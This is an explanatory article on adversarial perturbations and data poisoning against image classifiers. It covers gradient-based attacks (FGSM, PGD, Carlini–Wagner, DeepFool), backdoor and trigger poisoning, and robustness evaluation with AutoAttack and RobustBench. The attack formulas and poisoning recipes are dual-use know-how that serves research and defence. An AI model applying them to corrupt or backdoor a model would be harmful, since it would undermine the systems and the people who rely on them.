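# Data poisoning and adversarial perturbations against deep neural networks: how the attacks work and why small changes are hard to detect

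## How image classifiers are attacked during training and in use

Data poisoning and adversarial perturbation are attacks that make a machine-learning system give wrong answers. Most research on them concerns image classifiers, programs that take a picture and return one label from a fixed list, such as "robin" or "stop sign". Modern classifiers are mostly deep neural networks, which are long chains of simple arithmetic whose numerical settings, called weights, come from training on labelled pictures. An attacker can poison the data by altering the pictures and labels from which the network learns. An attacker can also alter a picture given to the trained network. The altered picture is called an adversarial example, and its difference from the original is the perturbation, δ.

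Wang and Luan (2026), in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era*, skip classical adversarial attacks because earlier surveys cover them so well. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) traces more than a decade of poisoning research, which now extends to large language models. Both kinds of attack are easiest to understand with images.

### Scores, loss and gradient

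A computer stores a picture as a list of numbers. The MNIST collection of handwritten digits, used in much of the early work, contains grey images of 28 by 28 pixels, so each digit is a list of 784 brightness values between 0 and 255. A colour picture has three values per pixel, for red, green and blue. Researchers often divide the values by 255 so that they run from 0 to 1.

A network multiplies these values by weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum and passes the results to the next layer, which does the same. The last layer produces one score per class. A standard final step, softmax, turns the scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each score and dividing each result by their total. With two classes and scores of 2 and 0, the probabilities are 0.88 and 0.12.

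The loss is a single number that measures how wrong that output is, given the correct label. It is commonly calculated as the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct class. The loss is about 0.13 when that probability is 0.88 and about 2.1 when it is 0.12.

The gradient is a list of slopes. Each slope tells how fast the loss would rise if one quantity went up a little while everything else stayed put. Backpropagation, the standard method, computes all the slopes in one backward pass through the layers. Training uses the slopes for the weights w and steps downhill, where x is the picture, y its correct label and η a small step size:

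w ← w − η ∇w L(x, y; w)

An attacker with the finished network holds w still, takes the slopes for the pixels, and steps uphill:

x ← x + η ∇x L(x, y; w)

The software is the same in both cases. Only the variable and the sign differ.

The direction of a perturbation matters far more than its size. In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) added random noise with a standard deviation of 1 to MNIST digits, whose pixel values range from 0 to 1. A person could hardly read the noisy digits, but the classifier still got 51% right. Perturbations about a sixteenth of that size, calculated to cause errors, reduced its accuracy to zero.

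A linear classifier's score is a weighted sum of its inputs, so the gradient with respect to the input is the list of weights, which is the same for every input. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first appeared in 2013) applies this to a detector of malicious PDF files that counts keywords. The attack on the linear version kept adding the keyword with the highest weight until that count hit its cap, then moved to the next one. Five to ten additions were almost always enough. Neural networks held out much better in the same test because their score was nearly flat away from the boundary between the classes, which left the attack almost no gradient to follow. Adding a term that pulled each malicious file towards known harmless ones got the attack moving again, so an attack that stalls for lack of a gradient is poor evidence that the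 model is safe.

### Changing the input, or changing what the model learns from

An attack in use fixes the weights and searches over perturbations. In the notation of Guo, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Vulnerabilities*, the adversarial image is x + δ, and for a classifier the problem becomes:

maximise L(x + δ, y; w) over δ, subject to ‖δ‖ ≤ ε

Here ‖δ‖ is some measure of the perturbation's size, and ε is the budget, the largest size allowed. Every pixel must also stay within its legal range. The usual method is to take gradient steps and, whenever a step leaves the permitted region, move back to the nearest point inside it. This method is not guaranteed to find the worst possible δ.

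Szegedy and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbation that makes the network output a chosen label. In *Wild Patterns*, Biggio and Roli (2017) argue that a real attacker has no reason to minimize the perturbation. Given a limit on its size, the attacker would use the full amount to cause a high-confidence error, so a security test should plot accuracy against an increasing limit. This is right for a spammer or a malware author, but the size of the smallest successful change still matters when the attacker must avoid being noticed by a person.

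Poisoning is harder to calculate, because the attacker changes the data and then waits for someone else to train. Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022), in *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, write it as a problem with two levels:

maximise L(V; w*) over δ,
where w* = the weights that minimise the training loss on D together with the poison P(δ)

D is the clean training data, P(δ) is the attacker's altered examples, and V is a set of clean pictures on which the attacker measures the damage. The second line represents the victim's training run. To decide whether to raise or lower a pixel's value in a poisoned picture, the attacker must know how the change would affect the final weights, which in principle requires retraining after every change.

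For some models, an attacker can calculate exactly how changing a training point affects the error. One is the support vector machine, which separates two classes with the widest margin it can and whose solution shifts smoothly as a training point moves. *Poisoning Attacks against Support Vector Machines* (Biggio, Nelson and Laskov, 2012) used this calculation to attack a classifier of handwritten digits. The attack flipped a digit's label and changed its pixels in the direction that increased the error. In the paper's example runs, adding one such point to 100 training samples raised the error from 2–5% to 15–20%. The training set was tiny and the model was linear. The poison was also not well hidden, because it had a false label and the attacked 7 visibly straightened towards a 1. For deep networks, the exact calculation takes too much computation and is too unstable, so attackers rely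 on approximations.

The same scheme also covers less noticeable attacks. To make a model fail only on certain pictures, the attacker minimises the loss on V, to preserve ordinary accuracy, plus the loss on the chosen pictures with the attacker's labels. If those pictures all carry a particular pattern, the model learns a backdoor, which is a fault that appears only when the input contains that pattern, called the trigger.

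### How large a change is

Three measures of size dominate the literature. The L0 norm counts the values that changed. The L2 norm is the straight-line distance: square each change, add, take the square root. The L∞ norm is the largest single change. Take four grey pixels with values 100, 150, 200 and 50, and alter them in three ways:

| Perturbation δ | New pixels | L0 | L2 | L∞ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
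| (10, 0, 0, 0) | 110, 150, 200, 50 | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| (8, 0, −6, 0) | 108, 150, 194, 50 | 2 | 10 | 8 |
| (5, −5, 5, −5) | 105, 145, 205, 45 | 4 | 10 | 5 |

The perturbations in all three rows have the same L2 norm. A limit of 8 on the largest change excludes the top row, while a limit of one changed pixel excludes the other two.

Papers often state an L∞ budget, the most that any one colour value may change, as a fraction such as 8/255, or about 0.031 on a 0 to 1 scale. On the usual 0 to 255 scale this is 8 steps, so a red value of 100 may end anywhere from 92 to 108. An attack may change every value at once, and a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. Guo and colleagues show a picture that the network VGG-19 labels a robin with 98.23% confidence but mislabels after changes of at most 4/255 per pixel.

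The choice of norm also affects how the perturbation looks. According to Biggio and Roli, L2 and L∞ limits spread a faint blur over the whole image, whereas a limit on the sum of the absolute changes (L1) concentrates the changes in a few pixels, like salt-and-pepper noise. None of these norms accounts for where in the image a change falls, which is one reason researchers also use similarity scores such as SSIM and LPIPS.

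### What the attacker wants and what the attacker can see

An untargeted attack on a classifier in use succeeds if it causes any wrong label, whereas a targeted attack must cause a particular one, which usually takes a larger change to the image. In poisoning, a "targeted" attack instead makes the model fail on particular images, while an indiscriminate attack lowers its overall accuracy. Biggio and Roli proposed separate terms for the two ideas in 2017, but surveys from 2025 still use "targeted" in both senses.

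In a white-box attack, the attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients directly. This is often unrealistic, but it shows the worst case, which defenders should know. A black-box attacker lacks the weights, but can send the model many queries and use its outputs to refine the input. Alternatively, the attacker can train a substitute model, called a surrogate, attack that, and hope the target also misclassifies the resulting input.

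Attacks designed against one model often work on another, though early success rates varied widely. In the PDF experiments of Biggio and colleagues, attackers using a surrogate trained on 100 files, a fifth as many as the real detector had, got almost as many malicious files through as attackers with full access. Szegedy and colleagues found that images of digits altered to fool one small network fooled a slightly larger one only 6.6% of the time. Digits altered to fool a heavily constrained linear model, with more than twice the distortion, fooled the larger network 47% of the time. Random noise about twice as strong as that distortion fooled it only 4.3% of the time.

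Biggio and Roli point out that even a black-box attacker knows that an image classifier takes pixels as input and roughly what kinds of picture it was trained on. Cinà and colleagues report that poisoning attacks mostly rely on surrogate models, and attackers seem to have little choice, because the model they are targeting does not exist yet.

### The families of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's taxonomy, sorts attacks by the system property they violate. An availability violation makes the system useless to everybody, while an integrity violation produces errors the attacker chose in a system that otherwise works. Clean-label poisoning, in which every poisoned example carries its correct label, appears in both categories. The table combines these categories with Cinà and colleagues' account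 of what each attack requires.

| Family | When it acts | What the attacker must control | Goal | What keeps it hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adversarial example | In use | The input, plus gradients, queries or a surrogate | A wrong label for this input | A small perturbation; the model itself is unchanged |
| Label flipping | Training | The labels of some training examples | Lower accuracy overall | The pictures are genuine; only the labels are false |
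| Indiscriminate clean-label poisoning | Training | Small changes to a large share of the training pictures | Lower accuracy overall | Correct labels and small perturbations |
| Targeted clean-label poisoning | Training | A small share of the training pictures, and knowledge of the target picture | A wrong label for the target picture | Correct labels; normal accuracy on everything else |
| Backdoor through the data | Training, then use | Some training pictures, often their labels too, and later the input | The attacker's label for any input with the trigger | Normal behaviour until the trigger appears |
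| Backdoor through outsourced training | Training, then use | The whole training run, and later the input | The attacker's label for any input with the trigger | The customer never sees the poisoned data |

The attacks in the table are not equally practical. Cinà and colleagues say that assuming an outsider could alter most of a training set is very demanding. In 2022 they also considered it unclear whether indiscriminate poisoning could seriously damage deep networks in realistic conditions. Poisoning outside the laboratory has been much cruder. Their examples include two cases that did not require solving a two-level optimisation problem. In one, people submitted mislabelled pictures to skew Google's image search. In the other, Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive language from its users, and Microsoft shut it down after 16 hours.

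### Three meanings of "hard to detect"

Papers call their attacks stealthy or imperceptible in at least three different senses, and evidence for one sense is not evidence for the others.

"Hard to detect" most commonly means that a person does not see the change. Often the only evidence for this is a small ε, which limits how much the pixels change but does not measure what people notice. Detection also depends on whether anyone inspects the images. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025) note in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning* that training sets are now too large and varied for anyone to check every sample, so even a visible patch in the corner of a few hundred images may go unnoticed. Label flipping leaves the images unchanged, but anyone who compares an image with its label will spot it.

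"Hard to detect" can also mean that a filter, software that screens inputs or training data, does not flag the example. Biggio and Roli argue that poison has to differ from the rest of the data to have any effect, and a filter can look for that difference. But it need not be a difference that a person would expect. They tested an object recogniser for the iCub humanoid robot that rejected any picture whose internal features lay too far from those of the training pictures. The filter caught small perturbations but missed large ones, which are easier for a person to see. When the attacker was allowed a large enough perturbation, the features of a picture of a laundry detergent bottle matched those of the class the attacker had chosen, though the picture still looked nothing like that class.

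The last meaning, that the trained model passes ordinary tests, applies mainly to poisoning. The usual test measures accuracy on clean pictures held back from training, and targeted and backdoor attacks leave that accuracy almost unchanged. Deep networks make this easier because, as Zhao and colleagues explain, they have enough capacity to memorise odd examples without losing much accuracy on normal ones. An indiscriminate attack is meant to lower accuracy, so the model fails the test and a customer who outsourced the training would reject it. The same test doesn't help against adversarial examples, because it contains none.

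### Early history

Research on these attacks began with spam filters. In 2004 Dalvi and colleagues, followed shortly by Lowd and Meek, showed that a few well-chosen changes of wording could get an email past a linear filter while leaving it readable. Attacks that poisoned spam filters and network monitors followed between 2006 and 2010, and in 2012 Biggio and colleagues used gradients to craft poisoned data against support vector machines. Meanwhile, some researchers hoped that nonlinear models would resist evasion. Šrndić and Laskov reported in 2013 that their most aggressive strategy worked on only 0.025% of malicious files against one such model, and guessed that the nonlinearity was protecting it. Later that year both co-wrote *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, which used a gradient-based attack to show that the guess was wrong. Szegedy and colleagues, working outside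 security, found adversarial examples independently the same year. According to Biggio and Roli, they wanted to see what deep networks had learned, so they looked for the smallest change that would alter a label and expected the object or its background to change visibly. Instead, the pictures looked the same as before, but AlexNet, a leading network of the time, labelled them "ostrich". The average distortion was 0.0065, which is under two steps out of 255 if the figure uses the same root-mean-square measure as the paper's digit experiments. Many later papers date the whole field from this result. Biggio and Roli object to this, and although they have an obvious stake in the matter, the publication dates support them. The deep-learning work did add scale and a very large audience, helped by *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), which introduced the fast gradient sign method,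 an attack that takes a single step.

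## The panda labelled a gibbon: adding noise along the gradient

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Ian Goodfellow, Jonathon Shlens and Christian Szegedy started with a photograph of a panda. GoogLeNet, a classifier trained on the labelled photographs in ImageNet, called it a panda with 57.7% confidence. After they added a speckled pattern that changed each pixel value by 0.007, GoogLeNet called it a gibbon with 99.3% confidence. GoogLeNet labelled the pattern alone "nematode", with 8.2% confidence, so the pattern was not a faint picture of a gibbon.

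In the units GoogLeNet works with, 0.007 is about one brightness step out of 255. According to KDnuggets' *Deep Learning Adversarial Examples*, the researchers altered the 32-bit numbers that enter the network, and the change was too small to affect the 8-bit values of an ordinary picture. If so, the change to the panda image was imperceptible, but saving the image as a normal 8-bit file would have erased the attack. Most later work allows changes of up to 4/255 or 8/255, which are four or eight whole steps, so those perturbations can survive in a file.

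A single example like the panda doesn't show how often the attack works. The paper's success rates come from smaller images. In a test on MNIST digits, where each pixel could change by up to 0.25 on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), a maxout neural network got 89.4% of the altered digits wrong, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A change that large is easy to see. The paper justifies it by pointing out that nearly all MNIST pixels are either ink or blank, so people can still read the digits. This is a much weaker claim than the one made for the panda, that people can't see the change at all.

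### From slopes to signs

The fast gradient sign method comes from treating the loss as a straight slope in the neighbourhood of the picture. Write g₁, g₂ and so on for the slopes of the loss with respect to the n input values. For a small perturbation:

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + gₙδₙ

An L∞ budget lets each δᵢ take any value from −ε to ε, whatever the others do, so the attacker can maximise the terms one at a time. Where the slope is positive the best choice is +ε, and where it is negative the best choice is −ε. This gives:

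x′ = x + ε · sign(∇x L(x, y; w))

The predicted rise in the loss is ε times the sum of the absolute slopes. The method changes each pixel by the same amount however steep its slope, so a pixel that barely affects the loss changes as much as the most influential one. Suppose three pixels have slopes of 0.5, −0.1 and 0.02, and ε is 8. The method changes them by 8, −8 and 8, for a predicted rise of 4.96. A step along the gradient itself, scaled so that its largest change is 8, would change them by 8, −1.6 and 0.32, for a predicted rise of 4.17.

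The attack needs a single backward pass, far less computation than the search Szegedy and colleagues had used a year earlier. It is exact for a linear classifier, because the slope is the same everywhere. Goodfellow and his co-authors trained a linear classifier to tell 3s from 7s, and its error rate rose from 1.6% on clean digits to 99% with a perturbation budget of 0.25. The perturbation was just the signs of the classifier's weights, and to a person it looked nothing like the difference between a 3 and a 7.

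### How tiny changes add up

Take a linear score, a weighted sum of the 150,528 values in a colour picture of 224 by 224 pixels. Let every weight have size 0.001, some positive and some negative, and let the budget be 8/255, or about 0.0314. Changing one value by the full budget shifts the score by 0.0000314, which is nothing. But if the sign of each change matches the sign of its weight, all the shifts point the same way:

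150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 4.72

Now choose each sign by tossing a coin. Every value still changes by 8/255, but about half the shifts cancel the other half, and the average total is zero. For independent terms the variances add up, so the standard deviation of the total grows with the square root of the number of terms:

√150,528 × 0.001 × 8/255 ≈ 0.012

The aligned noise moves the score 388 times as far as the other perturbation, although the two are the same size by every norm. The factor of 388 is the square root of 150,528.

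Suppose the score decides between two classes, and a score of 2.2 gives the correct class a probability of 90%. The aligned noise lowers the score to about −2.5 and the probability to about 7%. The random noise typically leaves the probability between 89.9% and 90.1%. Random noise would have to be 388 times stronger, or about twelve times the full range from black to white, to shift the score by 4.72 in a typical draw.

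Real weights vary in size, and if they follow a bell curve, the ratio drops from 388 to about 310. The paper also argues that the danger grows in proportion to the number of inputs, which assumes that the average weight stays the same as pictures get larger. The average weight may well shrink, but smaller weights weaken both kinds of noise equally, so the ratio between them still grows with the square root of the number of inputs.

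Resistance to ordinary noise is therefore weak evidence of resistance to crafted noise. Camera grain and compression errors do not depend on the network's weights, so their effects mostly cancel. Random noise would have to land 39 standard deviations from its average to produce even a tenth of the aligned shift, which would not happen in any realistic number of trials. Training on random noise helps little for the same reason. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on digits without noise, it got 89.4% of the fast gradient sign examples wrong. The error rate was 86.2% when they trained it with a random +ε or −ε added to each pixel, and 90.4% when they drew the noise uniformly from between −ε and ε.

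Deep networks are not linear, so the argument applies to them only as far as they behave linearly over small distances. The paper gives decent evidence that they often do. As the authors moved a digit further along the attack direction, the network's scores changed in nearly straight lines, and the wrong labels held over wide ranges instead of appearing in isolated pockets. A network whose units respond only to inputs close to a stored pattern still mislabelled 55.4% of the attacked digits, but its average confidence in those errors was 1.2%. Linearity does not explain everything, though, and *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment* (Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli, 2026) lists several rival explanations besides its own.

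### Projected gradient descent

If the loss curves within the budget, a single large step can overshoot or head the wrong way. Projected gradient descent, or PGD, takes many small steps and recalculates the slopes after each one. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, used this version:

1. Start from a random point within the budget around the original picture.
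2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
3. Move every value by a fixed step α in the direction of its slope's sign.
4. Pull any value that has left the budget, or the legal pixel range, back to the nearest permitted value.
5. Repeat from step 2 for a set number of rounds.

In symbols, with Π for the pulling back:

xₜ₊₁ = Π( xₜ + α · sign(∇x L(xₜ, y; w)) )

Suppose a pixel has an original value of 100, the budget is 8, the step is 2, and the random start puts the pixel at 103. Two upward steps take it to 105 and then 107. A third would take it to 109, which is over the limit, so it is set to 108. The other pixels have also moved by then, so the slope for this one may have changed sign, in which case the next step lowers it to 106. The fast gradient sign method would have moved the pixel to 108 in one step and stopped.

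PGD still finds only a local peak in the loss, and there might be a much higher one elsewhere. To check, Mądry and colleagues took five pictures each from MNIST and CIFAR-10, a collection of 32 by 32 pixel colour photographs in ten classes, and ran PGD on each picture from 100,000 random starts. The runs ended at many different peaks, about as far apart as random points in the permitted region, but the losses at those peaks were nearly the same, with no outliers. The researchers conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. If they are right, a network that withstands PGD should withstand all such attacks.

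### Training against the attack

Adversarial training builds the attack into the training run. In place of the ordinary loss, Mądry and colleagues minimise the loss on the worst permitted version of each picture:

minimise over w the average of [ maximum of L(x + δ, y; w) over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε ]

The attacker solves the inner maximization, and the defender solves the outer minimization. For each batch of pictures, the training program runs PGD against the current weights, replaces the pictures with the attacked versions, keeps the correct labels, and updates the weights with an ordinary gradient descent step. It then discards the attacked pictures because the weights they were made for have changed.

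It isn't obvious that this works, because the worst δ depends on the weights and the weight update ignores that dependence. For smooth losses, Danskin's theorem, a classical result in optimisation, justifies the shortcut by showing that the ordinary gradient with respect to the weights, taken at the worst δ, gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Deep networks don't meet the theorem's conditions, since their loss has kinks and PGD finds the worst δ only approximately. Mądry and colleagues acknowledge this and rely on their experiment, in which the loss on attacked pictures fell steadily during training.

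The CIFAR-10 experiment used a budget of 8 out of 255 and seven PGD steps of size 2. Each update needs seven backward passes for the attack and one for the weights, so it takes about eight times as much computation as usual. The network had reached 95.2% accuracy with normal training. After adversarial training it scored 87.3% on clean pictures, 56.1% under the fast gradient sign method, 50.0% under seven PGD steps and 45.8% under twenty. The ten-point drop from one step to twenty also shows that the loss is far from linear at this budget. The paper describes the result as "still far from satisfactory", but a normally trained network scores about zero under such attacks.

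*Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* reports that training against the one-step attack cut a network's error on attacked digits from 89.4% to 17.9%, but the test used the same attack as the training. Mądry and colleagues found that, at larger budgets, networks trained this way learn the narrow set of examples that one step produces and have no resistance to PGD. They also cite an earlier defence, tested only with one-step attacks, with a reported accuracy of 70% at a budget of 0.7 on the 0 to 1 scale. An attacker who can change each pixel by just over 0.5 can turn every picture into the same grey square, so the 70% can only have come from a weak attack.

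Training against PGD also depends on the network's size. Small networks trained this way predicted the same class for every picture, even though they could learn the task from clean pictures.

### Measuring robust accuracy

Robust accuracy is the share of test pictures that the model labels correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Nobody can check every perturbation, so researchers run strong attacks and count the pictures the model still labels correctly. Salvatore and colleagues point out that the result is an upper bound on robust accuracy, because a better attack might make the model mislabel some of those pictures.

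AutoAttack, which Francesco Croce and Matthias Hein published in 2020, is the usual test of robustness. It combines four attacks that need no manual tuning, and a picture counts as robust only if all four fail. Two of them, APGD-CE and APGD-DLR, are versions of PGD that adjust their own step size. APGD-CE uses the ordinary loss, while APGD-DLR uses a loss based on the gaps between class scores, which still gives useful gradients when the network is extremely confident. The Square Attack uses no gradients and instead tries random square patches of colour, which helps against models whose gradients are misleading. The fourth attack searches for the smallest change that makes the network misclassify the picture.

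*RobustBench*, by Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, tests an adversarially trained model on 50 CIFAR-10 pictures. The model labelled 46 correctly without an attack and 29 under ordinary PGD. The first attack in AutoAttack made the model mislabel 19 of the 46, and the second made it mislabel one of the remaining 27, which left 26. PGD had therefore overstated the model's robust accuracy by 6 percentage points, and two of AutoAttack's four attacks had not yet run.

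RobustBench is a public leaderboard based on AutoAttack. It accepts only models that have usable gradients, behave the same way every time and do not run an optimisation loop while classifying, because defences that break these rules often just make gradients hard to follow. Even so, two defences published at leading conferences in 2019 and 2020 are at the bottom of its CIFAR-10 table, with robust accuracies of 0.28% and 0.26%. The network from Mądry and colleagues scores 44.04%, less than two points below their own figure. Their conjecture about PGD has held up well for that network, though it did not imply that PGD would expose every bad defence.

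AutoAttack can also overestimate robustness. MeanSparse, a 2024 method that suppresses small variations in a network's internal signals, raised the best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy under AutoAttack from 73.71% to 75.28%. An adaptive attack, designed to account for the added component, reduced it to 73.10%, below the original model's 73.71%. RobustBench therefore ranks models by the lowest robust accuracy anyone has found.

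These are the best results by that measure for L∞ budgets:

| Dataset | Budget | Best robust accuracy | Clean accuracy of the same model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 8/255 | 73.71% | 93.68% |
| CIFAR-100 (100 classes) | 8/255 | 42.66% | 75.22% |
| ImageNet | 4/255 | 59.68% | 78.62% |

Normally trained reference models have 0% accuracy under attack on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the perturbation budget for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10.

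The records are getting old. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (2026) still lists the same CIFAR-10 model first, and Bunzel's *VanillaBench* (2026) notes that the newest model on the leaderboard dates from 2024. A better model may exist that nobody has submitted. Bunzel accepts the AutoAttack scores as reported and so names MeanSparse models as the most robust on both CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. On ImageNet, the adaptive attack lowers the MeanSparse model's score from 62.12% to 58.92%, which puts it third.

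Bunzel mainly examines how much ordinary accuracy robust models lose. Compared with normally trained networks of the same or a similar design, they lose an average of 7.6 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and 8.5 on ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 figure is rough because many of the comparisons are between similar designs, while all the ImageNet comparisons are between networks of the same design.

A high score also doesn't carry over to every other kind of damage. On 1,000 CIFAR-10 pictures with heavy artificial fog, Croce and colleagues found that a normal model classified 74.4% correctly, while three adversarially trained models classified between 22.0% and 38.8% correctly. Adversarial training does help on average across the full set of corruptions, which includes several kinds of noise and blur.

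### What larger training sets have bought

CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, and most of the recent progress on it has come from adding synthetic ones made by image generators. The RobustBench entries below all use wide residual networks, a standard design whose depth and width are given by the numbers in the network's name.

| Network | Year | Synthetic pictures added | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
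|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2020 | none | 85.29% | 57.14% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2021 | 1 million | 88.54% | 64.20% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2021 | 100 million | 88.74% | 66.10% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 2023 | 50 million | 93.25% | 70.69% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 2024 | 300 million | 93.68% | 73.71% |

With the same network, models trained on synthetic data had robust accuracy more than 13 points higher and clean accuracy 8 points higher. The training recipes also changed between papers, so the gain cannot all be attributed to the data. The quantity of data is not the only factor, because the 2023 model used half as many synthetic pictures as its 2021 predecessor and did better by 4.6 points. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, the 2023 paper, attributes the improvement to a better image generator. The model in the last row used six times as many pictures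 and a larger network, and gained only 3 points.

On ImageNet, the best robust accuracy has risen from 29.22%, for a 2019 network, to 59.68%. Bunzel counts only one model out of 30 that used extra data. The newer models instead have larger, more modern designs and better training methods.

Training on more ordinary photographs, without adversarial training, seems to improve robustness only slowly. In *The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness*, Zimmerli, Aczel and colleagues (2025) tested 36 models trained on between 1.2 million and 22 billion pictures. Their attacks, which included covering pictures with geometric masks, changing colours and adding other objects, had no size limit and did not use gradients. Each tenfold increase in training data went with a drop of about 3.2 percentage points in the attacks' success rate. On their fitted line, the success rate falls from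 about 36% with the smallest training set to 23% with the largest, which has over 18,000 times as many pictures. This probably overstates the benefit of more data, because the models trained on more data also tended to be larger, and a tenfold increase in model size went with a drop of 13.4 points. These tests do not measure resistance to PGD. Salvatore and colleagues note that CLIP, a model trained on a huge number of captioned web pictures, remains vulnerable to small calculated perturbations.

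More data may not raise robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 100% either. Zimmerli and colleagues describe a scaling study in which it levels off near 90%. This is partly because some attacked images also fool people, even though the perturbations stay within the standard budget. These images are not adversarial examples in the usual sense, because people no longer see the original class in them. The label scored as "correct" therefore differs from the one people would give.

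## The Carlini–Wagner attack: finding the smallest change that works

Projected gradient descent starts from a budget and looks for the worst picture inside it. Szegedy and colleagues had asked the reverse question in 2013: how small can a change be and still produce a chosen wrong label? Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to that question with a much stronger search. If C(x + δ) is the label the network gives and t is the label the attacker wants, the problem is:

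minimise ‖δ‖ over δ, subject to C(x + δ) = t, with every pixel of x + δ between 0 and 1

The smallest change that works on each picture shows how the network performs at every budget. Suppose the smallest successful changes to four pictures are 2, 5, 9 and 12 steps out of 255. The network then resists every attack on three of the four pictures at a budget of 4, on two at a budget of 8, and on none at 12. A test at a budget of 8 alone would show only that it resists on two. Like measured robust accuracy, the distance an attack finds is only an upper bound on the true value.

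### The shortest way across a straight boundary

For a linear classifier the smallest change has an exact formula. Take a picture with two pixels, both at 0.5, and a classifier with the score

s(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂ − 2.5

A positive score means "cat" and a negative one "dog". This picture scores 1, so it is a cat. The boundary is the line where the score is zero, and the shortest path to a line is perpendicular to it, which here is the direction of the weights w = (3, 4). The smallest L2 step is:

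δ = −s(x) · w / ‖w‖₂² = −1 · (3, 4) / 25 = (−0.12, −0.16)

The pixels become 0.38 and 0.34 and the score becomes exactly zero. Any further step in the same direction makes the picture a dog. The other norms lead to different answers:

| Norm to minimise | Change to the pixels | Pixels changed | L2 length | Largest change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L2 | (−0.12, −0.16) | 2 | 0.200 | 0.160 |
| L∞ | (−0.143, −0.143) | 2 | 0.202 | 0.143 |
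| L0 | (0, −0.25) | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |

Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *DeepFool*, extended the L2 formula to deep networks. DeepFool treats the network as linear around the current picture, computes the distance to the boundary with every other class, and steps to the nearest boundary. The real boundary is curved, so the step usually misses it. The method then recalculates and steps again until the label changes. Finally, it lengthens the total perturbation by 2% to make sure the picture crosses the boundary.

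On GoogLeNet, DeepFool's perturbations averaged 0.19% of the picture's L2 norm, compared with 4.7% for the fast gradient sign method. This comparison overstates DeepFool's advantage, because the fast gradient sign method is built for the L∞ norm and had to use one ε large enough to fool the network on 90% of the pictures. DeepFool's main advantage over the search used by Szegedy and colleagues was speed. On one CIFAR-10 network, the two methods' perturbations were almost the same size (2.3% and 2.4%), but DeepFool took about a second per picture and the older search took more than 50.

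### Distance plus a weighted penalty

The condition C(x + δ) = t is awkward for gradient descent, since a label either changes or doesn't and so has no useful slope. Carlini and Wagner replaced it with a penalty that shrinks as the picture gets closer to the target class. The L2 version of their attack is:

minimise ‖δ‖₂² + c · f(x + δ)

where f(x′) = max( max{Z(x′)ᵢ : i ≠ t} − Z(x′)ₜ , −κ )

Z(x′)ᵢ is the network's score for class i before softmax. When κ is zero, f measures how far the target class trails the leading class. If the scores are 6 for cat, 4 for dog and 1 for ship, and the attacker wants "ship", f is 5. Once ship leads, f stays at zero, so the optimizer reduces only the distance term, moving the image back towards the original as long as ship stays ahead. When κ is positive, f keeps falling until the target leads by κ points, which produces a larger perturbation and a more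 confident error.

Carlini and Wagner tried seven penalties on MNIST digits with random target classes. A penalty on the margin between scores worked every time, while one on the target's probability worked 55% of the time. The probability hardly changes near the original picture, then rises sharply close to the boundary. The attack therefore needed a c of about a million to get started, and a weight that large then made the distance term negligible. Scores change almost in a straight line between the original and the adversarial picture, so one value of c works all the way.

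To keep pixels legal, the attack searches over a new variable u for each pixel and sets:

x + δ = ½ (tanh(u) + 1)

The function tanh always lies between −1 and 1, so the pixel lies between 0 and 1 whatever u is. A u of 0 gives mid-grey and a u of 2 gives 0.98. Clipping pixels inside the penalty instead can leave a pixel stuck above its maximum, because the slope there is zero and later steps don't move it back. The tanh substitution is convenient, but it doesn't account for the attack's strength. In the same test, moving out-of-range pixels back into range after each step gave slightly smaller perturbations than tanh did (3.41 against 3.47).

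The constant c still has to be chosen. If it is too small, the distance term dominates and the label never changes, and if it is too large, the attack succeeds with more distortion than it needs. Carlini and Wagner used binary search to look for the smallest c that works, trying 20 values and running 10,000 gradient steps for each. They then rounded every pixel to a whole number on the 0–255 scale and, if rounding made the attack fail, adjusted single pixels until it worked again. The results can therefore be stored as ordinary image files, which may not have been true of the panda picture.

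Plain gradient descent works poorly for the L0 and L∞ versions. Counting changed pixels gives no gradient, so the L0 attack runs the L2 attack, finds the pixel whose change contributed least, and fixes it at its original value. It repeats this until the remaining pixels can no longer change the label. The L∞ norm gives a gradient only for the largest change, so gradient descent shrinks the change to one pixel while the change to another grows. The L∞ attack instead penalises every change above a threshold, and lowers the threshold by a tenth each time all the changes fall below it.

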